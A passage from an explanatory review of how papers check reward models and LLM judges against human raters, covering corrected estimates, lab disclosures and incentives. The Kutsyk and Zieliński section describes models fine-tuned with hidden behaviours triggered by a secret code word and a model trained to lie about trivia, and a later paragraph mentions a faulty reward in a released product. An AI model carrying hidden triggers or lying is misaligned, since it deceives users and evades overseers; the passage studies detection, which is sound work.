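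The results for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness have less support, because the human check covered only engagement in mathematics. At each step of writing an answer, the policy produced five candidate continuations, and a reward model chose the best. This raised average helpfulness from 0.58 to 0.67, as measured by a trained reward model for helpfulness. If the same reward model both chose the continuations and measured their helpfulness, this evaluation was circular.

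Shen and colleagues also tested how much errors in the reward model matter. They replaced half of its choices with random ones and report that accuracy in mathematics stayed at 95% of its earlier value. But most of that accuracy came from the policy itself. The gain over unguided generation fell from 7.8 points to 3.9, so randomizing half of the choices removed half of the benefit. The test also used random errors, which are easier to tolerate than consistent ones.

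Kutsyk and Zieliński provide the best example of the four because they used their human check to correct the results. They fine-tuned models to behave unusually only under certain conditions, such as switching to French after a secret code word. They compared their method for making models reveal such behavior with an older one. An LLM judge decided whether each of thousands of responses described the hidden behavior.

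Six raters repeated samples of the judge's work without seeing its verdicts or which method had produced a response. The raters were the first author, three volunteers and two language models. Because the samples contained extra examples of rare verdicts, the researchers couldn't simply average the ratings. They estimated the true share of correct reports as:

corrected share = j × p + (1 − j) × q

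Here j is the share of all responses that the judge accepted, p is the share of ratings of those responses in which the rater also accepted, and q is the share of ratings of the rejected responses in which the rater accepted. If the judge accepts 40% of responses, and raters accept 70% of those and 10% of the rest, the corrected share is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 34%.

The judge was too lenient, accepting about 25% more responses than the majority of human raters did. For six of the seven behaviors, using the raters' labels did not change where the new method came out ahead or behind, but other figures changed a lot. The judge counted 420 responses in which a model trained to lie about trivia admitted to a general habit of giving false answers. The raters' labels reduced this to roughly 110 to 150. By the judge's labels, the new method cut the rate of invented behaviors from 59% to 29%. With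 all raters' labels, the second figure rose to 35%, and with the volunteers' labels alone, the rates were 51% and 40%. The abstract still includes the claim that the method "roughly halves" the rate, which is more than the corrected figures support.

The corrections are themselves rough. For one behavior, the correction raised the new method's share of correct reports from 3% to 40%. The samples contained only about seven responses for each combination of behavior, method and verdict. Since the judge had rejected 97% of the responses in this case, almost the whole change depends on how the raters viewed a few rejected ones. A larger sample of rejected responses would have made this correction far more reliable. Readers can see the problem only because Kutsyk and Zieliński published the sample sizes and the raters' votes.

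### What laboratories disclose

Outsiders can't test the reward models of the companies that train the most widely used models, so readers depend on what those companies publish. Two OpenAI publications, four years apart, show how much what companies publish can vary, though two are too few to describe the industry.

"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports almost everything in the table above, including the reward model's accuracy at predicting held-out labelers' preferences and a final comparison judged by people, so readers can estimate how much the reward model might have missed.

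The 2026 account of the goblins in OpenAI's models discloses a reward that went wrong in a released product, which research papers rarely do. But an account written after a failure can't show which checks the reward signal passed before training began.

Developers who release their reward models can be more open, because users can repeat the tests. For example, the Skywork team's account of its labels and overlapping prompts reveals weaknesses that an accuracy score would not show.

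### Why practice lags

Cost is the most common reason for using a reward model, and it limits large human studies, but it doesn't explain why so many papers have no human check at all. Liu, Yi and colleagues paid their annotators $0.05 per judgment, with each judgment expected to take 20 seconds. At that rate, the invented group's check on 400 pairs would cost $60, compared with $1,200 or more at Lambert's price. Kutsyk and Zieliński relied on unpaid volunteers to rate 339 responses.

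Yang and colleagues found 179 papers that used both human raters and an LLM judge but didn't compare their ratings. In 76% of these, the people and the judge had rated at least one of the same qualities. For those papers, the comparison would mostly have required only a calculation, though in some the people and the judge may have rated different responses.

Incentives may explain part of this. In the studies by Shen and colleagues and by Kutsyk and Zieliński, the human check supported the main finding but made the improvement look smaller. A paper without such a check can report the larger number, and reviewers have nothing to compare it with. Liu, Yi and colleagues blame the field's focus on new training algorithms, which leaves less interest in data and evaluation quality. Neither explanation has been tested.

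Checks on optimized policies are also hard to run in practice, because all the reward model benchmarks that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed score a fixed set of responses. A team that wants to know whether a correction has made its policy overconfident has to train the policy, choose the features to measure and build the tests itself. Lamparth and colleagues argue that fixing this would require benchmark developers to provide tests on optimized policies and authors to state which features they consider unwanted, so that the tests can measure them.
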